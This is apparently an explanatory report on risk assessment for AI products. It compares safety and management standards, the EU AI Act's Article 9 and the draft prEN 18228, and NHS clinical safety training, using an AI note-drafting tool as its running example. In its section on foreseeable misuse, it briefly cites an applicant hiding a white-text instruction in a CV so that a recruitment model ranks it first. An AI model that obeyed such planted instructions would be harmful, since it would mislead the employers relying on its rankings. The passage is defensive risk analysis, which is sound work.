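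An incident log with few entries is weak evidence of safety. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed comments that doctors in a large US hospital system submitted about individual notes. The 470 doctors used the AI scribe for 50,123 consultations, but only 55 doctors left written comments, and one of them wrote 151 of the 467. Medication errors were the largest group of safety-related comments, at 18.5 per cent, but Dai and colleagues warn that the figures can't show how common such errors are, partly because doctors may correct a note without reporting it.

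The note-drafting team could learn more from the errors that the dose check stops. At the rates in the log, the practices produce two faulty drafts a day. Clinicians miss 0.4 a day, and the check holds 0.36 a day, or about 7 in a month of 20 working days. If clinicians began to catch only half of the errors, the check would hold about 18 a month. The provider would see this increase long before it could detect a change in the number of injuries. It could reopen the entry whenever the monthly count, excluding false queries, reaches 15. If errors are independent and nothing has changed, the count would reach 15 in fewer than one month in a hundred. A high count could also mean that the drafts have become worse, but the figures in the entry would be out of date then too.

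## What do the standards require?

Most of the practices described so far come from standards, documents in which a committee sets out an agreed way of doing something. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, counts 44 published standards from the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, and 48 more in preparation.

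Only some of these standards deal with risk, and a provider who chooses by title can easily pick the wrong one. The standards on risk belong to two traditions, product safety and organisational management, in which "risk" means different things.

### Two meanings of "risk"

Product-safety standards deal mainly with harm to people. Many of their definitions come from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is written for committees that draft safety standards and defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO 14971 uses this definition for medical devices, and ISO 12100 uses it for machinery. IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as the controls that shut down a boiler before it bursts, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles.

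Organisational standards deal with an organisation's objectives. ISO 31000, which offers guidance to organisations of any kind, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies that definition to AI. The effect can be good or bad, so a company's risk includes unexpectedly high sales. ISO/TS 24971-2, a guide to AI in medical devices, calls this definition useful for business risk management but warns that ISO 14971 defines risk differently.

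Suppose the note-drafting tool injures one patient every two years, and each injury costs the provider £200,000 in compensation, an average of £100,000 a year. If the provider buys insurance that covers all but the first £10,000 of each claim, its expected loss falls to £5,000 a year plus the premium. Under ISO 31000 this is a legitimate way to treat the risk, but in product-safety terms the risk is unchanged, because the tool still injures patients just as often.

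| | Product safety | Organisational management |
|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain? | Whether someone will come to harm | Whether the organisation will meet its objectives |
| Who bears the risk? | Patients, users and bystanders | The organisation |
| Can the outcome be good? | No | Yes |
| Does insurance reduce the risk? | No | Yes |

The traditions also differ over what makes a risk acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that evaluation under safety standards determines whether a product exceeds acceptable risk, while under ISO 31000 an organisation compares the risk with its own criteria. In practice, makers of medical devices set criteria too, but Guide 51 links acceptable risk to the current values of society, so they must be able to defend their criteria to people outside the company.

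The two can overlap, since an organisation may make patient safety one of its objectives. The voluntary AI framework from NIST, the US standards institute, has elements of both. It borrows from ISO 31000 and counts opportunities as well as losses, but it also lists harm to people among the consequences to consider.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. Independent auditors can certify an organisation against it, but not against guidance such as ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894. An AI provider may therefore offer this certificate when a customer asks for proof that the provider's product is safe.

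The certificate shows that an organisation has met requirements to assess its AI risks and, separately, how its systems could affect individuals and society. The organisation must also make somebody responsible for this work, and management must review it. A company without these arrangements would probably struggle to keep a hazard log up to date.

But the auditor examines the organisation's management and does not certify that a product is safe. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a paper on auditing AI, similarly finds that management-system standards and the NIST framework govern whether risk management happens, "not what testing the system reveals". The NIST framework also lets the organisation decide which risks to manage.

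A provider of the note-drafting tool that had only this certificate might still lack criteria for acceptable injury, an estimate of the risk from each hazard, and evidence that clinicians catch wrong doses. A good company would use its management system to produce all of these, but the certificate alone doesn't show that they exist, so a customer should ask for them directly.

The certificate would also not meet the main legal requirements discussed below. The English health service has its own standards. In the EU, ISO/IEC 42001 is not intended as a way to comply with the AI Act, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, a trade union confederation that takes part in the standards work.

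### Medical devices and English health software

Regulators in both the EU and the US recognise ISO 14971, so following it is a well-understood way for device makers to meet EU and US risk management requirements. The standard applies to devices with and without AI.

ISO/TS 24971-2, a supplement on AI, came out in June 2026. It goes through ISO 14971 clause by clause, with advice on issues such as biased data, information security and models that continue to learn after release. It does not change any requirement. The supplement draws on earlier work by AAMI and the British standards body BSI, which identified three ways AI medical devices differ from others. They learn from data, they may act with less human involvement, and even well-trained clinicians may find it hard to see how they reached a result.

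The supplement does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI, according to the scope published by BSI. ISO 14971 itself still applies to these devices, so their makers have the same duties as other device manufacturers but less help in carrying them out. The joint ISO and IEC committee is preparing guidance on the risks of generative AI, but that guidance isn't specific to medicine.

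In England, two further standards cover health software. DCB0129 applies to its makers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. Both have a legal basis in the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The NHS explains which software they cover. The table also includes ISO 14971 for comparison.

| Software | DCB0129 and DCB0160 | ISO 14971 |
|---|---|---|
| Health IT that is not a medical device, such as the note-drafting tool | Apply | Not designed for it |
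| Medical device software within a health IT system, such as a drug interaction checker in a prescribing system | Apply | Applies |
| Medical device software that stands alone | Do not apply | Applies |
| Software inside a physical device, such as an insulin pump | Do not apply | Applies |

A maker in the second row must meet both sets of standards. Much of the work overlaps, but the DCB standards cover only harm to patients, while ISO 14971 also covers harm to users, such as the nurse who operates a device. DCB0129 also requires the maker to give its safety case report to the organisation that adopts the software, whereas ISO 14971 lets the maker keep its risk management file private as long as it tells users about the significant residual risks.

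If the provider of the note-drafting tool added a feature that suggests diagnoses, the tool would probably become a medical device, and the provider would then need to follow ISO 14971 as well as DCB0129. The AI supplement would not cover the tool because it uses a language model. The provider could still use parts of the supplement, but would have to work out how far its advice on training data applies to a language model that another company trained.

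### Machinery and road vehicles

ISO 12100 gives machinery designers the order of preference for controls described earlier. IEC 61508 covers electronic controls and defines four safety integrity levels. Higher levels require a lower rate of dangerous hardware failures and stricter software development methods.

IEC 61508 predates modern machine learning and gives little guidance on it. Its tables recommend against using AI to correct faults at the three higher safety integrity levels, but that advice does not cover uses such as a camera system that recognises people near a robot. The ISO and IEC committee is preparing a series on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to deal with such cases.

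Car makers have three standards, each covering a different reason a car might hurt someone. At dusk, for example, a car might brake too late to avoid a pedestrian pushing a pram.

| Why the car brakes too late | Most relevant standard |
|---|---|
| A chip in the camera has failed | ISO 26262 |
| Every part works, but the low sun dazzles the camera | ISO 21448 |
| The training images included too few people with prams, so the model does not recognise this one | ISO/PAS 8800, together with ISO 21448 |

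ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, so it does not cover a camera that is working properly but is dazzled by bright light. ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, where a function is inadequate for the situation, and hazards that arise when the driver misuses a function in a foreseeable way. Engineers following ISO 21448 sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the team already knows about them. They then redesign the function to deal with the known hazards and test it widely to discover unknown ones.

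ISO 21448 leaves open how to specify and check the learned component itself. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses this by covering safety requirements for the model, the choice of data, and the argument that the trained model is good enough. In the example, the engineers would state which kinds of pedestrian the data must include and test each kind separately, but they would still have to decide how many images of prams are enough.

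These standards are not laws, but car makers commonly require suppliers to follow ISO 26262 by contract. The EU regulates cars under separate vehicle approval laws, so the AI Act's risk management duties don't apply to them directly.

### Article 9 of the AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it has a use the Act lists, such as recruitment. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) stresses that only the Act's own criteria, not any standard, can determine whether a system is high-risk.

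The Act uses the product-safety meaning of risk and extends it to fundamental rights. The table applies the main steps to a hypothetical tool that ranks job applicants.

| Step in Article 9 | Example |
|---|---|
| Identify and analyse the risks of using the system for its intended purpose | The tool gives a lower rank to applicants with career breaks, which puts many mothers at a disadvantage |
| Estimate and evaluate the risks, including those of reasonably foreseeable misuse | Recruiters read only the top 20 applications, although the instructions tell them to read all of them |
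| Evaluate other risks that emerge from data collected after release | Employers' records show that the tool rarely shortlists anyone over 55 |
| Adopt measures against the risks | The provider stops the tool from using career breaks and tests the rankings again |

After these measures, the provider must judge that the residual risk from each hazard is acceptable, and so is the overall residual risk.

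Article 9 of the Act requires providers to evaluate the risks of misuse, but it links the required measures to the step on intended purpose. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the article into questions for providers, keeps this link. Read literally, the Act would require a provider to evaluate the risk from recruiters who read only the top 20, but not to do anything about it. That reading would make the evaluation pointless, so a careful provider should not rely on it.

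Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If every large employer bought the same hiring tool, an applicant it ranked low might be unable to find work anywhere. No single provider could do much about that, so it may fall outside Article 9. The recruitment paper recommends that providers list the risks they treat as reducible and explain how they decided, so that a reviewer can at least challenge those decisions.

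Providers must consider how the measures interact with the Act's other requirements. Detailed logs, for instance, help an employer investigate an unfair rejection, but they also store more information about applicants. When a provider relies on instructions or training, it must consider what users are likely to know. The owner of a small shop may need a much fuller explanation of the rankings than a recruitment department.

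The Act requires testing before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance, but it does not specify the thresholds.

### The draft standard for Article 9

prEN 18228, the draft standard on AI risk management from CEN-CENELEC, is meant to turn Article 9 into a process that providers can follow. BSI published the original proposal, under which the standard would "mirror at least Article 9". ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that the European committee declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO and IEC.

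The May 2026 draft belongs firmly to the product-safety tradition. Its definitions of hazard, risk and residual risk come from Guide 51, and its scope excludes the management of risks that organisations themselves face. Its structure is close to that of ISO 14971, with some differences:

| Subject | ISO 14971 | prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability criteria | Part of management's policy and the risk management plan | A clause of their own, with separate processes for individual and overall residual risk |
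| Foreseeable misuse | Treated together with intended use | A separate subclause |
| Testing | No separate clause | A clause covering the test plan, tests in real conditions, monitoring and reports |
| Weighing benefits against a risk | A separate subclause | No subclause with this title |
| Monitoring | During and after production | Before and after release |

The acceptability criteria follow from a policy that management sets, as under ISO 14971. According to a note to the draft, consultation is useful when setting the criteria, including with people the system affects. An annex covers the evidence for the criteria.

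The draft goes further than ISO 14971 on rights. It counts any interference with a right as harm, even without material loss. It also separates qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions, from absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit. A provider can set a criterion for a qualified right by asking whether those conditions are met. Absolute rights are harder to fit into the method, because a risk assessment nearly always leaves some residual risk, and it is difficult to see what chance of violating an absolute right a provider could define as acceptable.

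The draft's definition of foreseeable misuse includes deliberate and accidental misuse by any type of user, and interactions with other AI systems. For the recruitment tool, this could include an applicant who hides an instruction in white text in a CV so that the model ranks it first, or another company's AI agent that submits a thousand applications overnight. Providers must consider misuse when they set their acceptability criteria, which removes the oddity in Article 9.

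The risk management file includes a written test plan. Providers may also test the system temporarily in the setting where people will use it, which can require participants' informed consent. For instance, a provider that tries the recruitment tool on real vacancies would have to consider what happens to applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects.

**Controls.** The draft has the usual hierarchy of controls, followed by verification and a check that the provider has dealt with every risk. Which controls are suitable depends partly on how independently the system acts. For example, a recruiter has time to object if a system only ranks applicants, but not if it also sends the rejection letters. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that providers of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, should record which actions need human involvement.

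The provider must also take account of the "state of the art", which the draft defines as generally accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. This definition is sensible for controls that engineers have used for decades. Accepted practice is much less clear for language models, and by the time experts agree on a control, developers may have moved on to a different kind of system.

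The provider evaluates the overall residual risk, meaning all the remaining risks together, using criteria from a process designed for that purpose. ISO 14971 also requires an overall evaluation, but the draft's evaluation is more demanding for an AI provider because it includes interference with rights, which can't be measured in the same unit as injury.

### Process without thresholds

The standards on product risk management are fairly strict about the steps of the assessment and the record of it, but they leave providers much freer to choose their methods. A provider can use either HAZOP or STPA, and either a risk matrix or a probability distribution.

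prEN 18228 also leaves the level of acceptable risk mostly to the provider. The law does not fill this gap. Gasiola and colleagues reviewed documents from the AI Act's original impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines and found no specific method for calculating risk.

Suppose a provider tests the recruitment tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equivalent qualifications. The tool shortlists 200 of the men and 170 of the women, so the women's rate is 0.85 times the men's. The tool would fail if the provider had set a minimum ratio of 0.9, but pass if it had set 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American employment practice. In both cases the provider would have defined a metric and a threshold in advance, as Article 9 requires.

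Two providers who both choose a threshold of 0.8 could still reach different decisions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.71 to 1.02, so the test is too small to show that the true ratio is above 0.8. A provider who applies the threshold to the measured ratio would release the tool, while one who applies it to the lower end of the interval would not. Neither could use its threshold as a defence if a court found that the tool discriminated unlawfully.

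There are good reasons not to put a single number in a general standard. One figure could not suit both a recruitment tool and a surgical robot, and ISO 14971 has worked for years without one. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 do give numerical targets, but only for random hardware failures. For software, both mostly prescribe development methods.

Without a number, though, providers set the limits they have to meet. Standards for particular uses could narrow the choice. A standard for recruitment tools, for example, could specify the metric, the minimum sample size and whether the threshold applies to the measured value or the confidence limit, even if it left the threshold to lawmakers.

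Any such choice also raises the question of who sits on the committee. The drafting is confidential, and the public normally has to buy the results. The German edition of the draft costs at least €173.40. Questions about transparency and the range of experts on the European AI committee were followed by a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to act on how standards bodies develop these documents. The case for openness seems stronger here than for a standard on screw threads, since the committee is helping to define how companies handle people's rights.

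### Legal force and dates

A provider does not have to use a European standard to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes how harmonised standards, which European bodies write to support EU law, help providers demonstrate compliance. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that conforms to it meets the requirements it covers. A provider who takes another route has to show compliance without this presumption of conformity.

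prEN 18228 does not yet have this status. The record for the CEN-CENELEC draft shows that it went out for comment and a vote on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months after the due date, with publication forecast for 30 March 2027. In Germany, the public consultation on the CEN-CENELEC draft ran until 11 November 2026.

The final stage may be quick because, under the measures in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that wins the first vote can skip the second. The committee then deals with the comments in the next edition, so the first edition could contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

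A failed vote doesn't always cause a long delay either. The draft on quality management for AI providers failed its vote in January 2026 and received 1,288 comments. The committee revised it, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July as the first standard in support of the AI Act. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

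That standard, EN 18286, covers the provider's quality management system, of which the Article 9 process is one part. A provider can therefore already use a harmonised standard for the overall system, but not for the risk assessment. The risk draft also depends on another unfinished standard, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. By July 2026 the committee had split that document into three parts, so the reference in the May draft was out of date.

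The missing standards are one reason why the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
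| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

If prEN 18228 appears on schedule, providers of recruitment tools will have about eight months to adapt to the final version, and the Commission will also need time to cite it, so providers would be unwise to wait. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* proposes a way to check compliance in the meantime that draws on ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001. These standards can supply a sequence of steps, but the provider has to use the Act's definition of risk instead of theirs. A recruitment company might do better to start with ISO 14971. Although it is a medical standard, it deals with harm to people, and the European draft shares most of its structure. The company would then have to add fundamental rights, which ISO 14971 does not cover.

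## What does risk-management training add to design expertise?

The standards set out the steps of an assessment, but people still have to think of the hazards, estimate the probabilities and decide whether the evidence is good enough. The introduction to ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019) describes the standard as a framework for systematically applying "experience, insight and judgment". The engineers who built the note-drafting tool have plenty of experience with the software, but they may know much less about clinics and may never have used a systematic method for finding hazards.

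### What Clinical Safety Officers learn

In England, the makers of health software and the organisations that use it must each appoint a Clinical Safety Officer. NHS England's *Digital Clinical Safety training* is a set of courses for these officers and the people who work with them. It begins with a basic online course for all staff, followed by an intermediate online course with eight sessions. People who pass the intermediate course can attend a practitioner workshop for those who want to become Clinical Safety Officers.

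The intermediate sessions follow the assessment cycle fairly closely, although the titles are broad and the match is approximate:

| Session | Step of the assessment | Use for the note-drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction to clinical safety and safety standards | Establishing which rules apply | Working out that DCB0129 applies to the provider and DCB0160 to each practice |
| 2. Clinical risk management system | Planning the work and assigning responsibilities | Deciding who may accept a residual risk |
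| 3. Clinical risk management process: activities | Finding hazards, estimating risks and choosing controls | Running the what-if workshop |
| 4. Clinical risk management process: deliverables | Recording the assessment | Writing the hazard log and the safety case report |
| 5. Hazard assessment | Describing and rating each hazard | Separating a wrong dose in the signed note from its causes |
| 6. Deployment, use and decommissioning | Assessing the system where people use it, until they stop | Making sure a practice doesn't lose unsigned drafts when it gives up the tool |
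| 7. Clinical safety incidents | Monitoring and reopening the assessment | Deciding whether an incident reveals a new cause |
| 8. Assessment module | None, since it tests the learner | – |

The formal training is too short to make anyone an expert. The practitioner workshop lasts less than six hours, including registration, with an optional two and a half hours of video beforehand. NHS England also offers a refresher course, which emphasises describing hazards accurately and showing that controls work. Those may be the skills officers find hardest to maintain.

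None of the session titles mentions machine learning or statistics. An officer could complete the whole series without learning how many error-free drafts it takes to support a claimed error rate.

Supervised practice probably teaches more than a one-day workshop. The National School of Healthcare Science has trainees carry out a complex risk assessment using ISO 14971 and asks them to consider when to seek help from a senior clinical engineer or risk manager. Knowing when to ask for help is especially important with AI because few people understand both clinical practice and the model.

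### Skills that design work rarely teaches

Engineers who make aircraft or pacemakers often learn risk assessment on the job, but a developer who has only worked on consumer software may never have needed it.

One of the main skills is tracing how a software error could affect people where the software is used. Suppose a GP tells a patient to stop taking a diuretic during any stomach bug, because dehydration could damage the kidneys, and the software's draft note omits this advice. A developer might record a missing sentence, while an assessor would ask who reads the note next. If the patient falls ill, forgets the advice and phones the surgery, the nurse who answers has only the note to rely on. The omission could therefore contribute to a kidney injury weeks after the consultation, even though the GP gave the right advice.

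Assessors also learn to search for hazards systematically. Developers search carefully too, but they usually look for ways the software departs from its specification, and they can reasonably stop when the tests pass. An assessor using HAZOP has to consider every guide word for every function, even after finding an obvious hazard. This is tedious, and many entries reveal no hazard, but it forces the team to examine functions that everyone assumed were harmless.

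A third skill is applying acceptability criteria as written. Designers often adjust their targets, which is sensible when a small loss of speed saves a lot of money. In a risk assessment, the same habit lets a team move the limit after seeing the result. Suppose the plan for the note-drafting tool requires the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for clinicians' catch rate to be above 75 per cent. Clinicians catch 80 of 100 planted errors, but the interval starts at about 71 per cent, so the control fails. The team could add another control or plan a larger test, but it may not keep testing until it gets a result it likes. If clinicians caught 320 of 400 errors in the larger test, the interval would start at about 76 per cent and the control would pass.

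Finally, assessors learn to argue from evidence to a safety claim. Suppose a pilot produces 20,000 notes and no reports of injury, and the provider wants to claim that the tool injures fewer than 1 patient in 10,000. By the rule of three, the pilot supports only a claim that the rate is below about 1 in 6,700. Even that assumes that staff would have noticed every injury, connected it to the note and reported it. A developer used to showing that features work may not think to ask whether a dangerous tool could also have produced no reports.

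Whether courses make people better at any of this is a question for experiments, and a certificate of attendance cannot answer it.

### Who counts as competent?

According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, a Clinical Safety Officer must be a senior clinician with a current registration from a professional body, such as the General Medical Council, and must have sufficient training in clinical safety and clinical risk management. A general practice without a suitable person can ask its commissioning organisation or local network of practices for advice.

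The rule favours people who can trace what happens to a patient. Registration also gives the officer professional duties that do not come from the employer. But the rule does not require any knowledge of software, and "sufficient" can be interpreted broadly. A doctor with the minimum training could be the right person to assess an appointment system but badly unprepared to assess a language model.

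ISO 14971 has a broader rule that people who do risk management tasks must be competent through education, training, skills and experience, and that the manufacturer must keep records of this. Where appropriate, they need to know the device, how people use it, its technologies and risk management methods, though the manufacturer can spread this knowledge across a team. The guidance to the standard suggests 11 topics for educating risk management experts, including probability and statistics, ethics and liability, and ways to verify that controls are effective. This is a more mathematical education than the English syllabus appears to offer.

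Past experience is less useful for assessing the risks of machine learning. BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) explains that assessors often draw on clinical knowledge and experience with similar devices to identify risks. If there are no similar devices, they are more likely to miss hazards or underestimate risks. BSI's guide has an annex on personnel qualifications. ISO (2025) put the final draft of the guide's international successor, ISO/TS 24971-2, to a vote. That draft kept the clause on competence but had no such annex.

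The published successor also leaves a good deal to the team's expertise. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) praises its examples of hazards but notes that it names problems such as sample size and data label reliability without developing them. A clinician and a safety engineer who follow the document closely could still need a statistician to address those problems.

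For AI more generally, CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, has a separate clause on staff competence. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), an October draft of what became EN 18286, gives more detail. Under that draft, a provider must work out which competences its staff need, considering the intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and type of AI. It must keep evidence that staff have those competences and check whether any training was effective. It must also have access to people who understand the legal requirements on fundamental rights. The committee revised the draft before publishing the standard, so the final wording may differ.

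People with experience of medical harm may know little about discrimination or privacy law. Another draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), covers a related profession and is forecast for publication in July 2027.

The functional safety standards IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 call for organisations to manage competence for each role. Under IEC 61508, an organisation should demand greater competence from its staff when the possible consequences are more serious, the integrity level is higher or the design is more novel. Twenty years of work on boiler controls would therefore not automatically qualify an engineer to assess a camera that recognises people near a robot.

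### Independence

Training helps an assessor recognise a problem, but it doesn't remove the reasons for overlooking one. Even a well-trained designer shares the assumptions behind the design, and often has the same manager and deadline as everyone else on the project.

Suppose the engineer wrote the dose check to compare only the numbers in the signed note and the prescribing record. The check would pass a note with 125 mg when the prescription was for 125 micrograms, a thousandfold error. If all of the engineer's tests used milligrams, none of them would reveal the flaw. The engineer is likely to repeat the assumption when reviewing the tests, while someone new to the work is more likely to ask about units.

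Independence also protects the assessor from pressure. If the manager who promised a release date also decides the assessor's promotion, the assessor has a strong reason to find the evidence convincing. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 therefore require more independence for functions with higher integrity levels. The table shows who may carry out the functional safety assessment, which judges whether the system is as safe as it needs to be. Integrity levels in the same row are not equivalent.

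| IEC 61508 level | Minimum independence | ISO 26262 level | Minimum independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | A person who did not do the work | A (lowest) | No assessment required |
| 2 | An independent person or department | B | Assessment recommended, by a different person |
| 3 | An independent department or organisation | C | Someone from another team, with a different direct superior |
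| 4 | An independent organisation | D | Someone from another department or organisation, with separate management, resources and release authority |

Where IEC 61508 gives two options, the more independent one is appropriate if the design is complex or novel, or if the organisation has little experience with similar designs. A safety function that depends on a learned component would often meet at least one of these conditions.

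ISO 26262 makes an exception to its sliding scale for reviewers of the original hazard analysis, who need the highest degree of independence whatever the integrity level. The level comes from that analysis, so a team that rated a hazard too low would otherwise also reduce the independence of the people checking its work.

British defence projects often appoint an independent safety auditor, who checks whether the project has followed its safety plan and reached sound conclusions. The auditor doesn't write the hazard log or choose the controls, because they would later have to audit their own work.

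A Clinical Safety Officer, by contrast, often writes the safety case and works for the organisation that wants to release or use the product. England's arrangement provides some independence because the provider and the practice each employ an officer, and the practice's officer can question the work of the provider's officer. This only helps if the practice's officer examines the provider's reasoning instead of copying its hazard log.

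The October 2025 European draft from CEN-CENELEC also mentions review by a cross-functional team of independent experts as one way to verify the work on risks to fundamental rights, but does not require it.

### How AI teams worked without formal methods

Two interview studies from 2022 describe companies where few people had risk-management training. The interviews took place before ChatGPT was released and the AI Act became law, so they are a poor guide to how common any practice is today, but the obstacles they describe are still worth looking for.

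In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people from six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning: 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. None had expertise in safety engineering. To look for risks, they read about similar technologies, imagined best and worst cases, and worked through questions written inside their companies. Engineers tested models for accuracy and for differences between groups of people, and some managers reviewed how product teams had done their work.

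People at four of the six companies described formal ethics reviews, but the interviewees did not share a definition of risk. One product manager observed that sociologists started from harm and engineers from failure. Companies rewarded product teams for launches and research teams for publications, so both could see an assessment as a delay. When several teams used the same dataset, it was sometimes unclear who should check it, and people who found a problem did not always have the power to fix it.

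The researchers then introduced FMEA and STPA, taking about five minutes to explain each method and ten to discuss it. Interviewees liked the structure, and many thought the methods would be most useful early in development. But one product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person" and change what they rewarded. These short discussions can't show whether people could use the methods well on a real product.

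In a second, smaller study, *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) approached 37 people and interviewed eight: four in industry, three consultants and a university instructor. Some of the others may have stayed away because talking about known risks can create legal liability. Only one interviewee described a formal process that the company tracked. Teams recorded hazards in spreadsheets, which made it hard to keep the analysis up to date with the software. One interviewee had developed a new hazard analysis method, and the company liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's schedule.

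Some of the obstacles were more organisational than methodological. One team usually left a designer out of discussions of hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title." Some organisations avoided looking for hazards because they might be culpable for any they knew about. One company paid employees a bonus if a possible failure they had reported later happened. This may have encouraged people to speak up, but employees apparently received nothing if their warning led the company to prevent the failure.

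The instructor taught students to draw fault trees but saw no evidence that they used them in later work. A course is unlikely to change much if employers give its graduates no time to apply what they learned.

### What a safety specialist can miss

Machine-learning engineers can reasonably object to handing the assessment to safety specialists, because someone who doesn't understand how a model learns may not know which questions to ask. Martelaro and colleagues report that analysts may not understand how an algorithm works internally and may struggle to divide the system into parts.

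BSI gives the well-known example of an image recogniser trained to tell wolves from huskies. Many of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the software learned to recognise the snow. A test on similar photographs could have produced a high score. An assessor who knows about this type of failure would ask for pictures of huskies in snow, but one who doesn't might accept the score.

The equivalent problem in the note-drafting tool could be harder to see. Suppose the developers try 20 versions of the model on the same 1,500 drafts and choose the one with the fewest errors. Some of its advantage will probably be luck, so its error rate on those drafts is likely to underestimate its rate in use. A Clinical Safety Officer who sees only the final test report would have no reason to suspect this. The developers need a fresh set of drafts to measure the chosen version's error rate.

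A separate safety team can also understand a problem and still fail to get it fixed. One systems engineer told Martelaro and colleagues that other engineers withheld details because they did not consider the systems team "technical enough". Rismani and colleagues found that ethicists and social scientists outside the product teams often identified the risks. Their rewards did not depend on a product launch, which helped them stay independent, but they had to persuade the people who controlled the model before anything changed.

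A separate team may also see the product only shortly before release, when it is too late for anything but the weaker controls.

### A mixed team

AAMI's guidance deals with these gaps by spreading the knowledge across several people. Its examples include the following roles, shown here with questions each person might raise about the note-drafting tool.

| Person | Knowledge | Possible question |
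|---|---|---|
| Engineer or scientist | The technology and how it works | Does the model make more errors near the end of a long consultation? |
| Clinical expert | Medical practice, hazardous situations and possible harm | Which drugs are dangerous even if the dose is only slightly wrong? |
| Risk management owner | The risk management process | Did we set this criterion before we saw the test result? |
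| Regulatory specialist | Safety rules in each country where the product is on sale | Would the new feature make the tool a medical device? |
| Staff who handle complaints | Complaints and reports of harm | Which errors would clinicians never notice, and so never report? |

Dividing the roles among a team seems better than trying to find one person who knows everything. Outside specialists can fill some of the roles, provided the maker records what competence they need and the evidence that they have it. A provider that buys its language model from another company may need outside specialists anyway, because none of its own staff know how that company trained the model.

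But putting these people in one room doesn't guarantee that they will listen to each other. The nurse may not challenge an engineer about the model, and the engineer may defer to a doctor's guess about how often a wrong dose causes harm. People from different professions may also use "risk" or "failure" to mean different things. A short course could help even if it makes nobody an expert, because it gives the team a common vocabulary and a procedure that requires everyone to contribute. Both the engineers and the clinicians should take it, and the clinicians also need some teaching about how models fail.

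The case for mixed teams comes mostly from professional experience. Neither interview study tested whether mixed teams produce better assessments than separate teams. Mixed teams also take more time, and one product manager told Rismani and colleagues that it was costly to find the right experts, explain the product to them and get them into the room.

A mixed team isn't independent either, because it includes people who designed the product. Its work still needs a reviewer from outside the project, and somebody has to be able to act on what the reviewer finds. The October 2025 draft from CEN-CENELEC would require providers to make one specific role responsible for overseeing risk management and approving the controls. For the note-drafting tool, the person in that role should be able to delay a release. The outside reviewer should have access to the test data, including results for the 19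 model versions the developers rejected.

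## Do trained analysts and formal methods find more hazards?

People who recommend formal risk assessment usually recommend a structured method, trained analysts and some independence from the designers. Each could help without the others. For example, developers can use HAZOP by themselves, and an outside expert can look for hazards without a structured method. Researchers have run several experiments on methods, but few on training and apparently none on independence.

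None of these experiments can measure what share of all the hazards an analyst found, because nobody has a complete list. Researchers instead compare analysts' lists with each other, or with accidents and incidents that staff have reported.

### Two teams and one military requirement

In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) studied two companies competing for a British defence contract. The Ministry of Defence was paying both to work on the same equipment, and each had to analyse the equipment's safety under the same standard. Both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. Their lead analysts were full-time safety engineers whom the ministry's assessor considered competent, and the companies recorded 344 and 350 hours on the related tasks.

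An independent safety auditor then matched the hazards in the two logs. One company had listed 40 hazards and the other 41, with 35 on both lists and 46 in total. The hazards that only one company listed included excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation, though both seem obvious in hindsight.

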